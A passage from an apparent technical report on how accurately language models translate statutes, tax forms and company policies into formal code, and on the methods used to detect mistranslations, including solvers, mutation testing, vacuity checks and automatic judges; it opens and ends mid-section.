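Legal programs also don't have to pass a test comparable to finding a proof. A mathematician gets stuck trying to prove a false statement, but a benefits program with a wrong rule still runs and pays the wrong amount. The nearest equivalent to a failed proof is a complaint from someone who was refused money. Complaints are less likely to reveal overpayments, just as failed proofs are less likely to reveal statements that are too weak.

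Mathematicians can also correct an unclear source more easily than programmers encoding a statute, who cannot revise its text. Attempts to formalize Erdős Problem 978 showed that its wording lacked several necessary conditions, and the published problem now includes them. A company can clarify its own policy in the same way.

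## How accurately language models write formal rules

Language models now do much of the encoding that lawyers and programmers used to do by hand. A typical system retrieves the relevant text, names the variables, writes the rule, compiles the code (checks that it is well formed and makes it runnable), repairs it using any error messages, and tests it on example cases.

The meaning can change at most of these steps. For the invented benefit rule, a system that retrieves only a section on income will miss a student grant exception in another section. If it names a variable `income` without specifying a period, somebody may later enter monthly figures, and almost everyone will fall below the ceiling of 20,000. When it writes the rule, it can confuse `>` with `>=`. The compiler detects none of these errors because it checks the code against the programming language's grammar, not against the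 law.

Some projects give the model a smaller role. *Machina Pauliana* (2026) covers a Dutch insolvency rule that allows the reversal of transactions that harmed creditors. People wrote the rule by hand in Catala, and the language model only supplies the inputs, so it can get the facts of a case wrong but cannot change the rule.

### Repairs that only remove the error message

Suppose a model encodes the grant exception by comparing two dates:

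```
if grant_start <= application_date:
    return 0
```

For a resident without a grant, `grant_start` is empty, and Python stops with an error because it cannot compare an empty value with a date. Either of these changes gets rid of the error:

```
# Version A
if grant_start is None or grant_start <= application_date:
    return 0

# Version B
if grant_start is not None and grant_start <= application_date:
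    return 0
```

Version B is right. Version A refuses the benefit to everyone without a grant. The error message identifies the failed comparison but not what the law requires, so a model that only has to remove the error could choose either version.

A failed test is more informative because it comes with an expected result. But the repair then moves the program towards whatever the person who wrote the test believed. In Bae's study of Korean firms, a program went back to the model for repair if it violated properties that Bae had derived from the law. One property assumed Bae's reading in the dispute over what happens to firms when the addendum's protection ends. If a model's program had used the other reading, the model would have had to change it to pass.

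### US tax forms with models of late 2026

The most recent large test uses US tax forms and their instructions, which leave less to interpret than the tax statutes. In *Law And Order* (Han, Takashima and colleagues, 2026), models wrote one Lean function for each calculated box on 26 federal and state forms, producing a program of more than 10,000 lines.

Han and colleagues compared three methods. In the simplest, the model writes the program in one pass. In self-debugging, it then revises the program using feedback from running it. The third method, Law&Order, compares every box in the program's output with the same box in worked returns from OpenTaxSolver, a free tax package, and has the model rewrite the functions for boxes that differ. They graded the finished programs on separate returns from TaxCalcBench and counted a return as correct only if every box matched.

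| Model | Tax year | One pass | Self-debugging | Law&Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 2025 | 95.0% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-6 | 2024 | 100% | 86.3% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2025 | 52.5% | 95.0% | 85.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2024 | 92.2% | 76.5% | 92.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2025 | 17.5% | 37.5% | 95.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2024 | 29.4% | 72.5% | 35.3% |

For 2024, self-debugging made good programs worse, reducing GPT-6's correct returns from 51 out of 51 to 44 and Opus's from 47 to 39. Neither repair method is consistently better. With GPT-5.5, Law&Order did much better than self-debugging for 2025 but much worse for 2024. Even with Law&Order, Qwen 3.6 8B, a weak model, got about 55% of the boxes right but no entire return.

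Han and colleagues contrast Law&Order's 100% with 66% for the most advanced language model. GPT-6 scored 66% when it calculated the returns itself, with web search but without writing a program. The program it wrote in one pass scored 95%, so most of the improvement came from writing a program and little from the repair method. The comparison is also rough, because the percentages for 2025 fit 50 returns for direct calculation and 40 for the programs, although Han and colleagues say the test set had 51. Even if the 40 returns were a random sample, a perfect score on them would be compatible with an error rate of up to about 7%.

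Opus's one-pass score was much lower for 2025 than for 2024, possibly because the model had memorized the older rules in training. The cap on deducting state and local taxes, for example, rose from $10,000 to up to $40,000 for 2025. Bae's US results also suggest that memorization matters. Without any legal text, Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote programs that matched the tax calculator TAXSIM to within a dollar on 97.0% of returns, compared with 97.3% when it was given the statute and the yearly amounts. A high score on well-known law may therefore reflect memorization more than translation ability.

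### Errors that the test returns did not reach

One wrong function can make most tax returns incorrect. GPT-5.5's Law&Order program for 2024 calculated 91.4% of boxes correctly but only 35.3% of returns, mainly because an error in line 35a, the refund, made every return with a refund incorrect. Errors also accumulate, because some boxes depend on chains of up to 30 calculations.

Other errors never affect the score. The 2024 test returns used 98.6% of the boxes but only 73.1% of the branches (the alternative paths a program takes depending on the facts), so a program could be wrong in more than a quarter of its branches and still get every test return right. The returns that guided the repairs covered 44.0% of the branches.

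Han and colleagues looked for such errors by comparing Opus's functions with reference code for 50 randomly chosen boxes. For each box, an AI coding tool tried either to prove that the two functions always agree or to find an input for which they differ. It proved agreement for 43 boxes and found differences for seven. Opus's function was wrong in six of those seven. In the other, the reference code was wrong because it used $400,000 for qualifying widowed taxpayers instead of the $200,000 specified in the instructions.

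Opus's Law&Order programs calculated about 98% of the boxes in the test returns correctly, but 12% of the sampled functions were wrong for at least some taxpayers. Because the sample had only 50 functions, the true share of wrong functions could be from about 5% to 24%. The 43 proofs don't rule out errors that Opus's programs share with the reference code.

One of the six errors was a missing colon in Opus's function for Virginia's age exemption, which applies to people aged 65 or older. The function searched the input for the label `SpouseDOB`, but the actual label was `SpouseDOB:`. It found no date of birth, gave no error message and did not apply the exemption for a spouse born in 1956. A test return without an older spouse would not reveal the error.

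### Earlier tests on tax law

Older experiments used much weaker models, so their scores are out of date, but they show what kinds of mistakes to look for. Gogani-Khiabani, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM Agentic Approach for Legal-Critical Software*, had models write programs for six tasks from US tax guidance and compared the programs with their own reference program. Claude 3.5 passed every test case on basic tax brackets. On retirement payments, its programs passed an average of 31%, even when it was told to reason through the rules first. The average rose to 85% when several copies of the model took the roles of tax expert, programmers and senior programmer, and to 95% when a tester was added.

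A typical mistake was to apply the highest rate a person reaches to their whole income. In their example, the rate is 10% on the first $11,600 and 12% on the next part, so someone with $20,000 owes $1,160 + $1,008 = $2,168. A program that taxes all of it at 12% charges $2,400. Checking that people with higher incomes pay more tax does not reveal this mistake, because tax also rises with income under a flat 12% rate.

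Gogani-Khiabani and colleagues therefore compare how fast the tax rises between different incomes. One formula in their paper is meant to reject the flat tax, but the flat tax satisfies it. The formula requires two rates of increase to differ by less than 0.12, and under the flat tax both rates are 0.12, so the difference is zero. The formula is itself a specification that fails to express what they intended. Another of their tests works, and it requires the average rate of increase to be higher over a range that crosses a bracket boundary than over one that ends at the boundary. The correct rate is 10% from $5,000 to $11,600 and about 11.1% from $5,000 to $20,000. The flat tax gives 12% over both ranges, so it fails the test.

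*Translating Tax Law to Code with LLMs* (Lorenzo, Pietromatera and Holzenberger, 2025) tested how well models translate French tax and benefit law into Catala, using 89 provisions that lawyers and computer scientists had already encoded. The models received the names and types of the variables, so the test did not cover mistakes in defining them. The best model, a version of Qwen2.5-Coder with extra training on Catala, wrote valid syntax for 93.3% of the provisions. Lorenzo and colleagues did not run the code on cases, so this figure does not measure how often the code would calculate the right amount.

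The reference version of one housing benefit rule expires on 1 October 2023, but the model's version expires at the end of that year, three months too late. In other cases the provision did not contain the end date, and the model made one up. The fault was in the retrieval step, so even a better model would have needed more text. Another output left out an exception that began "except in the case of". It also contained a syntax error, but correcting the syntax would not have restored the exception.

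*Large Language Models for Executable Tax Code Generation* (2024) found that documentation and better prompts made more Catala programs compile, but models still had many difficulties reasoning about tax law.

Bae describes two newer projects. Ahmad, Komarov and colleagues generate Catala code from German statutes, and Yadamsuren, Platt and Diaz use language models to formalize US tax provisions and find inconsistencies in them. According to Bae, researchers or experts wrote the answer keys for both, so a model could still score well if it misread a provision in the same way as the key.

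### Valid code, matching code and correct results

Lorenzo and colleagues' results for GPT-4.1 show that compile rate is a poor guide to meaning. When the number of worked examples in the prompt increased from four to 16, the share of outputs with valid syntax rose from 69.7% to 88.8%. A measure of similarity to the reference code rose only from 50.4% to 52.2%, which is well within the margin of error.

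Similarity to the reference code is also a poor measure of meaning, as in the copyright experiment. In one case, the reference code applied a rule before 1 May and the model's code applied it up to and including 30 April. The model lost points even though these conditions are equivalent. A wrong date, however, can change a rule's meaning while changing only a few characters of the code.

The choice of measure can change the score of the same programs considerably:

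| Programs | One measure | Another measure |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, French law (Lorenzo and colleagues) | Valid syntax: 93.3% | Similarity to the reference code: 61.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, US tax for 2025, one pass (Han and colleagues) | Correct boxes: 89.3% | Correct returns: 52.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Korean firms (Bae) | Agreement with the author's program: 98.9% | Agreement with firms' statements: 89.0% |

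None of these measures accounts for how much an error costs. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) uses real penalties for tax errors to estimate the cost of using its system. The best version translated the rules into logic in advance and showed the model similar examples when it translated the facts of a case. Its estimated cost was well below real-world averages.

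### Company policies as rules for chatbots and agents

Companies also use language models to turn written policies into rules for other AI systems. Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks compare a chatbot's answers with a policy such as a staff handbook. A language model drafts variables and logical rules from the policy, which the customer can edit and test. When the chatbot answers a question, language models translate the question and answer into the same variables. A solver, a program for logical problems, then determines whether the answer follows from the rules, contradicts them, or does neither. If the models' translations differ too much, the service reports that the wording is ambiguous.

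Suppose a handbook contains the sentence "Full-time staff may take parental leave after 12 months." A model could encode it as:

full_time ∧ months ≥ 12 → leave_allowed

The chatbot tells a part-time employee that she cannot take leave. Most readers of the rule would agree, but the solver cannot confirm the answer because nothing about part-time staff follows from the rule. If the encoder replaces "if" with "if and only if", the solver confirms it. The solver would still confirm it if another page of the handbook gave part-time staff leave after 24 months and the model had missed that page, because it checks answers against the encoded policy rather than the written one.

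Amazon advertises an accuracy of up to 99% for these checks, which is the company's own best-case figure. *Closing the Loop* (2026) mentions 99% soundness, outside law, for a method in which models formalize the same text several times and software checks whether the versions are equivalent. If soundness means that the method rarely approves a wrong answer, it doesn't account for right answers that the method fails to approve. A checker that approved 100 of 1,000 right answers and one wrong answer would be correct in 99% of its approvals but would miss 900 right answers. To measure the accuracy of Amazon's checks independently, someone outside the company would have to work out the answers from the written policies without seeing the encoded rules.

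For agents, which are AI systems that take actions, Amazon uses Cedar, its open-source language for access rules. An administrator describes a rule in plain English and a language model drafts it in Cedar. The software then checks each action against the rules before the agent can carry it out. Take the policy "The agent may refund up to $500, unless the account is under review":

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"refund", resource)
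when { context.amount <= 500 };

forbid (principal, action == Action::"refund", resource)
when { context.under_review };
```

Cedar refuses any action that no rule permits, and a `forbid` overrides a `permit`. But if a request does not include the field `under_review`, the second rule causes an error, and Cedar ignores a rule that fails in this way. The refund then goes through. Cedar has a validator that can warn about the problem if the administrator has marked the field as optional. The model can satisfy the validator by ending the second rule in either of two ways:

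```
// Allows the refund if the information is missing
when { context has under_review && context.under_review };

// Blocks the refund if the information is missing
unless { context has under_review && !context.under_review };
```

The English sentence does not make clear which is right, and an administrator who sees only that the warning has disappeared will not know that the model chose between them. The $500 limit is also ambiguous. An agent that refunds the same customer $400 twice complies with this rule both times, although the company may have meant $500 in total.

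### From programmers' requests to conditions

Shuvendu Lahiri's research applies the same idea to ordinary programming. A model turns a request into a postcondition, a statement that every correct result must satisfy. If the request is to remove duplicates from a list, the model might write "no number occurs twice in the result", but an empty list also satisfies that.

Adding "the result contains exactly the numbers that occur in the input" rules out the empty list. But it also settles the ambiguity in the request, because it rules out dropping every number that occurs twice. Users can resolve the ambiguity themselves if they are shown both possible results for a sample list and asked which is right, which takes less effort than reading a formula.

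Even incomplete conditions can be useful. In 2024 Lahiri and colleagues reported that postconditions written by language models of the time, including GPT-4, caught 64 real historical bugs in Java projects. That count doesn't measure how often the conditions express everything a programmer wanted.

### Models compared with people

None of the benchmarks above gave lawyers or programmers the same task as the models. The closest comparison is the sample of 50 tax boxes, in which Opus made six errors and the reference code made one.

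GPT-6's perfect scores on tax returns are hard to compare with the bankruptcy experiment, in which only two of 15 teams built a correct tool, because GPT-6 had more guidance. It had step-by-step instructions for each box and, for the repairs, returns with the right answer filled in. The teams worked from a statute and had no worked cases to correct their programs against.

In *Rules as Code vs. ChatGPT* (2024), Perron and Logie, two Canadian government lawyers, encoded the legal definition of "navigable water" by hand in Blawx, a tool for people who don't program, and compared its answers with ChatGPT's. The definition looked simple, but encoding it revealed complications. For example, water without public access can still qualify if at least two people own land along it. Blawx gave accurate answers, while ChatGPT's contained significant errors. But ChatGPT answered the questions directly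 without encoding the definition, so the result does not show how well it would have done so. Current models are also much stronger.

Lorenzo and colleagues suggest using a model's code only as a first draft for the pairs of lawyers and programmers who write Catala, who spend hours on each section of tax law. They have not yet measured how much time this would save, which depends on how long it takes to find a wrong date or a missing exception in code that already compiles.

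## Methods for detecting a divergent translation

A program with a silent divergence compiles and runs, so somebody has to look for the error deliberately. There are seven common ways to look. To compare them, take the invented benefit rule and plant the same error each time. The rule pays residents whose income "does not exceed 20,000", but this program refuses them at exactly 20,000:

```
def monthly_benefit(resident, income, has_grant):
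    if not resident or has_grant:
        return 0
    if income >= 20000:      # should be >
        return 0
    return 100 - max(0, income - 15000) // 500
```

A resident at the ceiling gets nothing instead of 90. Everybody else gets the right amount.

### Scenarios written by experts

An expert, preferably someone other than the programmer, invents a few people, works out by hand what each should receive, and compares the answers with the program's.

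| Resident | Income | Student grant | Expert's answer | Faulty program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 12,000 | No | 100 | 100 |
| Yes | 15,900 | No | 99 | 99 |
| Yes | 20,000 | No | 90 | 0 |
| Yes | 20,001 | No | 0 | 0 |
| Yes | 12,000 | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| No | 12,000 | No | 0 | 0 |

Only a test case at the ceiling, with an income of exactly 20,000, exposes the error. A set of 1,000 incomes drawn at random from the whole numbers between 0 and 20,000 has only about a 5% chance of including 20,000. An expert who knows that programs often go wrong at thresholds will include that case, but if the expert also takes "does not exceed" to mean "is less than", they will set the expected answer to 0 and the test will pass.

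Good results on test cases can therefore coexist with many errors, as they did in Claude Opus 5.5's programs for US tax forms.

Scenarios can also test a formal specification before anyone has written a program. *IronSpec* (Goldweber, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes how to do this in Dafny. Suppose a specification requires only that the payment lie between 0 and 100, and that it be 0 for incomes above 20,000. A tester picks a result known to be wrong, a payment of 0 at an income of exactly 20,000, and asks the verifier to prove that the specification rejects it. The proof fails, but this is inconclusive because verifiers sometimes need extra hints to find a proof. The tester then asks for a proof that the specification accepts the payment. That proof succeeds, so the specification is too weak to rule out the error.

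Property-based testing uses software to generate such cases in large numbers. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Property-Based Testing*, a post on the blog Proofs and Intuitions, reports that the technique flagged missing requirements in around 10% of the human-written specifications in widely cited benchmarks. Some of these omissions may be deliberate, since a specification can leave a choice to the programmer.

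### Differential testing with a solver

Differential testing needs a second encoding instead of expected answers. If a second programmer wrote `>` where the first wrote `>=`, the two programs differ only at 20,000. Random inputs would probably miss this difference too, but a solver can treat both programs as formulas, search for an input on which they disagree, and return 20,000. If the tester excludes that income and runs the search again, the solver finds no other difference, which proves that the programs agree everywhere else.

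Nine language models encoded European Union law, and Vernie and Grabmair used a solver to compare the encodings. The difficult step is matching the inputs before the solver runs, because encoders rarely use the same ones. One encoding might have a single yes-or-no input for whether a term was individually negotiated, while another splits this into several questions. Vernie and Grabmair had Claude Opus 4.6 match the concepts, and the solver compared each pair of encodings at the most detailed level that both shared. For every disagreement, the solver looked for the shortest list of facts that guarantees different results. Software then grouped similar disagreements, and Opus turned one from each group into a short story that a lawyer could judge, such as the one about the gym manager's clause. This produced 148 stories for the ten provisions.

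The matching can hide disagreements because the comparison leaves out anything below the shared level, so two encodings with little in common have few points on which they can differ. Among pairs where the comparison covered less than 20% of the structure, 97% agreed on every case. Vernie and Grabmair therefore counted only pairs with at least 40% coverage, about half of which agreed. They chose Opus for the matching because its answers varied least when they repeated the task, but they could not measure whether its matches were right. Two lawyers might match the concepts differently, for the same reasons they might read the law differently.

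A solver also can't determine which of two encodings is correct. Someone has to read the law to decide whether the resident with an income of 20,000 should get 90 or nothing.

### When two encoders make the same mistake

If both programmers mistakenly write `>=`, their programs give the same result at every income, so differential testing doesn't detect the error. How often programmers make the same mistake depends on what causes their mistakes.

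Suppose two people each encode the same 1,000 yes-or-no clauses and each gets 10% of them wrong. If their mistakes are independent, both are wrong about 1% of the clauses (0.1 × 0.1). But suppose that 100 of the clauses have misleading wording, and that each encoder misreads 90 of those and only 10 of the other 900. Each still has an error rate of 10%, but the expected results are very different:

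| | Independent mistakes | Misleading wording |
|---|---|---|
| Both encoders right | 810 | 881 |
| Only one wrong | 180 | 38 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 81 |
| Share of agreements that are wrong | 1.2% | 8.4% |

Both encoders are now wrong about eight times as many clauses. Disagreements have fallen from 180 to 38, however, so someone who sees only those would conclude that the encodings had become more reliable.

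In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 programmers write separate programs from one specification and ran them on a million test cases. The programs failed on the same cases far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. In the bankruptcy experiment, several teams likewise decided that people who had paid child support could not file at all.

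Vernie and Grabmair found a case of two language models making the same mistake, so language models do this too, but one case does not show how often. Language models learn from much of the same text, so nine models are unlikely to provide nine independent readings. Adding a source that does not depend on reading the statute, such as official records, may help more than adding a model from another company.

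### Relations between cases

A metamorphic test checks a relation between two results, so the tester doesn't need to know the correct value of either. For the benefit, one such relation is that a higher income never raises the payment. The tester runs the program on many pairs of incomes and looks for a pair that breaks the relation.

The planted error does not break it. The payment falls from 91 at an income of 19,999 to 0 at 20,000 and stays there. In fact, the relation misses all four of the faulty encodings in the table at the start of the report, including the one that pays low earners a bonus, because that bonus also shrinks as income rises. It does catch an encoder who counts steps below the ceiling instead of steps above 15,000:

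```
return 100 - max(0, 20000 - income) // 500
```

This pays 80 at an income of 10,000 and 90 at 15,000.

The planted error can be found with a more specific relation, which states that between 15,000 and 20,000, an extra 500 of income lowers the payment by exactly 1. The faulty program pays 91 at 19,500 and 0 at 20,000. But to apply the relation to this pair, the tester has to know that a resident on exactly 20,000 still qualifies. Relations that can detect more errors also repeat more of the rule, so they are more likely to contain a misreading themselves.

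A metamorphic relation can also be false for the law being tested. The US earned income tax credit rises with earnings at low incomes, so a test that forbids a credit from rising with earnings would reject a correct program. Such errors matter most when software repairs programs automatically. According to Bae, Rohan Padhye proposed metamorphic tests for language models' legal reasoning in 2024, and the Synedrion project now has a language model infer relations from tax law and uses them to correct its tax programs. Bae points out that Synedrion does not check whether a relation encodes only one reading of the law. If a relation does, the repair step will push every program towards that reading.

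### Specifications that never apply

A verifier may accept the faulty program because the specification does not apply to anyone. Suppose an encoder wants to specify the reduction for residents without a grant but gets one number wrong. In words close to code, the requirement is:

```
if income <= 15000 and income - 15000 >= 500
then payment = 100 - (income - 15000) // 500
```

The condition requires an income of at most 15,000 and at least 15,500, which is impossible, so every program satisfies the specification. A vacuity check replaces the conclusion with a contradiction, such as "payment = 1 and payment = 2". If the verifier still reports success, no case meets the condition. When the encoder changes the 15,000 in the condition to 20,000, the requirement covers the ceiling and the verifier rejects the faulty program.

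Certora's *Checking Specifications* describes the same check for smart contracts. The software adds the impossible statement `assert false` to each rule, and the proof should then fail. The contradiction is usually less obvious than in the example, because it tends to come from several conditions that are each reasonable. Goldweber and colleagues cite a case from January 2022, when the lending company Notional Finance found that its verified contract allowed someone to spend the same money twice. Part of the specification was vacuous, and people who had inspected it had not noticed.

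The best-known figures come from chip design, where engineers use model checkers, programs that explore every state a design can reach. A requirement such as "every request gets a reply" passes vacuously if the design never sends a request. In *Efficient Detection of Vacuity in Temporal Model Checking* (2001), Ilan Beer, Shoham Ben-David and two colleagues reported that, in their experience at IBM, typically 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first runs on a new hardware design, before engineers had corrected anything. They also reported that vacuous passes there had always pointed to a real problem in the design, its specification or the description of its surroundings.

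Many vacuity checkers alter parts of a specification and report the parts whose alteration doesn't change the result. Ben-David and Kupferman write in *A Framework for Ranking Vacuity Results* that users often find these reports very informative but regard some as meaningless. For example, if a specification requires the payment to be at most 100 and also at most 200, the second requirement is redundant but harmless.

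Certora cautions that passing a vacuity check is not a good measure of how much a specification covers, because a rule passes if even one input reaches its conclusion. A requirement that applied only to incomes of exactly 15,500 would pass, and the planted error would remain.

### Planting errors on purpose

Mutation testing measures how well a check catches errors by deliberately introducing them. The tester starts with the correct benefit program, changes `>` to `>=`, and runs the verifier again. If the specification requires only that payments be between 0 and 100 and that incomes above 20,000 receive nothing, the verifier also accepts the altered program, which shows that the specification needs a requirement for an income of exactly 20,000. At Balancer, introducing a trade that charged too little would presumably have satisfied both proved properties and so exposed the gap before the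 attack.

The security company CertiK found a much larger gap this way. CertiK's *The Move Prover* describes a contract that creates a new digital coin and stores the right to issue more of it in the owner's account. The specification required the owner's account to hold this right after the contract's setup function ran, and the verifier, the Move Prover, confirmed it. As a test, the engineers changed the code to destroy the right instead of storing it. The Prover still confirmed the specification, and it even accepted one that required `false`.

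The cause was one line in the specification of a library that the setup function calls. The setup function first checks that the account belongs to the coin's creator, whose address was 0x1234 in the example. It then calls a library function that compares the account with the address of the coin's code. The Prover could not yet express that address, so the library's specification always gave it as 0x0. Because 0x1234 is not 0x0, the Prover derived that the setup function always stops with an error. Everything the setup function's specification required after a successful run was therefore vacuously true.

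Two optional settings in the Prover detect this problem. CertiK now uses them routinely but warns that they miss other contradictions. The engineers had read their own one-line specification, which was correct. To find the fault by reading, they would have had to check the specifications of every library their contract used.

IronSpec, a tool from Goldweber and colleagues, alters the specification instead of the program. Suppose the specification requires a payment of 0 if `income > 20000`, and the program contains the planted error. IronSpec changes the condition to `income >= 20000`, which is stricter, and the program still passes. The program therefore pays nothing to someone with an income of exactly 20,000, which the original specification does not require, and IronSpec reports the difference. The correct program pays 90 at 20,000, so it fails the stricter version and IronSpec reports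 nothing.

Many such reports are harmless, so a person has to judge each one. For example, if a specification requires that eligible residents get at least 50, IronSpec can tighten this to "more than 50" and the program still passes, because no eligible resident gets less than 90. To reduce the number of reports, IronSpec discards changes that make a specification vacuous or no stricter than before, and shows only the strictest of several related changes. IronSpec may miss an error that the program and the specification share.

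Goldweber and colleagues tested the specifications of six real verified systems and found ten errors, all of which the systems' developers confirmed. A tool of about 300 lines, much simpler than mutation, found five of them by looking for inputs and outputs that the specification fails to mention. Two of those five were in an encryption library from Amazon Web Services, whose specification would have accepted a program that "encrypts" every message as a single zero byte. The library's code appeared to be correct, but a later change could have broken it and still passed verification.

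The tools found ten errors in six systems, which is impressive because experts had already verified the software. The detection rate can't be calculated, because nobody knows how many errors the tools missed.

### Translation back into prose

People who can't read code can check a translation by comparing the original rule with a description of the code in ordinary language, written by a language model that has not seen the rule. For the planted error, a careful model would write "Residents with an income of 20,000 or more receive nothing". A reader can see that this conflicts with "does not exceed 20,000" in the original.

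A less precise model might write "Residents above the income limit of 20,000 receive nothing", which is a natural way to describe an income limit but hides the error. A model can also describe correct code inaccurately and send the reader looking for an error that isn't there. A program with a fixed phrase for each symbol, which always renders `>=` as "or more", would avoid both problems, but its prose would be very stiff.

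In *Sage*, Hirtz, Jafarrahmani and colleagues (2026) avoid translating formal statements back into prose because they consider that step lossy. Their system writes Lean statements of competition problems, and a language model checks each one directly against the original problem for missing, wrong or extra parts. This removes one translation step, but the reviewer is then a model rather than a person who knows what the problem means.

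Vernie and Grabmair rely on Opus to turn the solver's findings into stories, but did not measure how accurately it does so. If a story leaves out a fact that separates the two encodings, the lawyer's answer concerns a different case from the one the solver found.

The Clover project, which Sun (2024) describes, compares code, a formal specification and a description in ordinary language. If the specification requires a result of 90 for an income of 20,000 and the code returns 0, a verifier can find the conflict without using the description. The comparison is most useful if the three texts have different authors, because a model that misreads "does not exceed" and then writes all three will produce texts that agree with each other but not with the original rule.

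### Automatic judges of mathematical statements

Developers who produce thousands of Lean statements cannot have an expert read them all, so they use software to check whether each statement matches its source.

In *ShadowBench*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) start with a correct formal version of each theorem, checked by mathematicians. They split it into simpler consequences, called shadows, that together are equivalent to the whole. A new statement passes if Lean can prove every shadow from it and prove it from the shadows. For the benefit rule, one shadow might be that eligible residents with incomes up to 20,000 receive 100 minus the reduction, and another that everyone else receives nothing. The version with the planted error implies the second shadow but not the first. Proving the statement from the shadows is meant to catch anything an encoder added.

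Two mathematicians judged the statements that AI agents had written for these theorems, most of them at postgraduate level. The published percentages correspond to 242 statements, of which 43 matched the intended theorem:

| Judge | Wrong statements accepted (of 199) | Right statements rejected (of 43) | Agreement with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean's own check of the code | 199 | 0 | 17.8% |
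| Panel of three language models | 13 | 39 | 78.5% |
| Automatic proof of equivalence | 12 | 35 | 80.6% |
| Rejecting everything | 0 | 43 | 82.2% |
| Shadows | 0 | 3 | 98.8% |

The line for rejecting everything is a baseline added for comparison, not a result from the study. Rejecting every statement would match the experts' judgments 82.2% of the time, because that share of the statements was wrong. The panel of three language models did worse, even though each model voted three times. The shadows did much better, and their only three mistakes were false alarms caused by differences in naming.

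This accuracy depends on already having a correct formal version to use as a reference. Han and colleagues had to withdraw one topology problem because its reference was wrong. Once a correct reference exists, building the shadows takes about ten minutes per theorem, and they can then be used to grade any number of attempts. A new theorem, or a statute that nobody has encoded, has no reference.

Without a reference translation, a language model has to compare the English and the Lean directly. *MathAtlas* (Patel, Arias and colleagues, 2026) tested such judges on 200 theorems and definitions from graduate textbooks. CriticLean, a model trained for this task, had correctly judged 82.6% and 86.4% of the items in two older collections of easier mathematics. On the graduate material, it correctly judged 80% of definitions and 75% of theorems and exercises. A smaller version of CriticLean fell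 to 56% on the theorems and exercises, little better than chance. GPT-5.2 did best when its instructions included examples from the same textbooks, scoring 86% on definitions and 80% on theorems and exercises. These percentages combine misses and false alarms, so they don't show which kind of mistake the judges made.

Newer models still miss many errors when they have to locate them. For *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization*, Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026) had experts link each phrase of 460 mathematical texts to the corresponding Lean code and mark every mismatch. The resulting benchmark, FaithAlign, also includes the surrounding definitions and conventions. GPT-6 Astra, the best of eight models on the main measure of defects, found every defect in 34.3% of the faulty items. It did so in only 4.5% of items with two or more defects, which implies about 71% for items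 with one. A statement may therefore still be wrong after someone corrects the one error that a model reports.

Astra had particular trouble with defects that depend on a definition elsewhere in the book, failing to link 68.6% of them to the right passages. Legal encoders face a similar problem when an exception is in another section of an act.

Feng and colleagues also removed the surrounding text from some items so that nobody could tell whether the Lean version was faithful. One textbook theorem is about a vector space V, and an earlier page explains that its scalars can be real or complex. Without that page, a reader can't tell whether a Lean version for complex numbers alone is faithful. Of 85 such items, the best model recognized only 28.2% as undecidable and usually gave a definite verdict on the rest. A judge that did the same would approve either version of the student grant condition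 without mentioning that "already receives" is ambiguous.

### Fifty-six changed labels

All these scores treat the experts' judgments as correct. Zhao, Zou and colleagues (2026) checked that assumption in *FYAN* for ConsistencyCheck, a collection of English and Lean statements that experts had labelled consistent or inconsistent. They took 300 statements, half with each label, and compared two judges that use the same language model. One asks the model directly for a verdict. The other, FYAN, has the model pair up the parts of the two texts. Ordinary code then grades each pair from 0 to 3 and gives the whole statement the lowest of those grades. In the benefit rule, the pair "does not exceed 20,000" and `income < 20000` would get a 0, and so would the whole translation, however many other parts were correct.

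When Zhao and colleagues went through all 300 statements again, they changed the labels of 56, every one from consistent to inconsistent. This changed the scores considerably:

| Labels | Judge | Errors missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Direct verdict | 27 of 150 | 8 of 150 |
| Original | FYAN | 19 of 150 | 39 of 150 |
| Re-verified | Direct verdict | 75 of 206 | 0 of 94 |
| Re-verified | FYAN | 46 of 206 | 10 of 94 |

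Under the original labels, the direct verdict is more accurate overall than FYAN, at 88% against 81%. Under the new labels, with both judges' answers unchanged, FYAN is more accurate, at 81% against 75%.

Only eight of the 56 changes involve a Lean statement that clearly differs in meaning from the English, so not every change reflects an expert error. In one of the eight, a condition about two permutations contradicts another condition, so the theorem is vacuous. Another 36 statements are equivalent to the English, but a reader needs an argument to see it, and Zhao and colleagues accept only equivalences that are obvious at a glance. The remaining 12 depend on an assumption or reading that the English does not state. For example, one exercise asks for a proof that every normal operator on a complex inner-product space has a square root. The Lean version adds that the space has finite dimension,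 which the textbook assumes throughout. The original experts accepted this addition, but Zhao and colleagues do not, because the exercise does not state it.

The experts were clearly wrong about 8 of the 150 statements they had approved (about 5%), whereas 37% of the 150 fail the stricter standard. Most of the difference comes from disagreement about what "consistent" means. The people who applied the stricter standard also built FYAN to enforce it, so FYAN has an advantage under the new labels, although the direct judge's instructions contained the same standard.

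An automatic judge's test score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what counted as an error when the test data was labeled. A judge that agreed with every original label would have approved the vacuous theorem.

The choice of judge also depends on how common errors are. Suppose 140 of 1,000 statements are unfaithful, about the rate in the sample from Formal Conjectures, and both judges perform as they did under the original labels. FYAN would catch about 122 of the errors and raise 224 false alarms. The direct verdict would catch about 115 and raise 46 false alarms. Zhao and colleagues think false alarms do little harm, because software rewrites the flagged statement, while later proofs may build on a missed error. If an expert had to examine every alarm, 178 more false alarms would be a lot of extra work to catch seven more errors.

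### Which errors each method can find

The methods work best in combination because they miss different errors. A solver finds a misplaced payment ceiling that random tests miss, but only if somebody has encoded the ceiling correctly elsewhere. Mutation can show that a specification does not cover the ceiling, and an expert can then say what the payment at the ceiling should be.

None of these methods detects a difference between the published rule and what its drafters intended if nobody wrote that intention down. Suppose again that the drafters wanted the benefit to shrink to nothing at the ceiling, but a typist left a zero out of the reduction. Two careful encoders would agree on a payment of 90 at 20,000, the specification would require it, and a translation back into prose would match the published rule. An expert could expose the mistake only by knowing what the drafters wanted and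 writing it into a scenario.

| Method | Can find | Cannot find |
|---|---|---|
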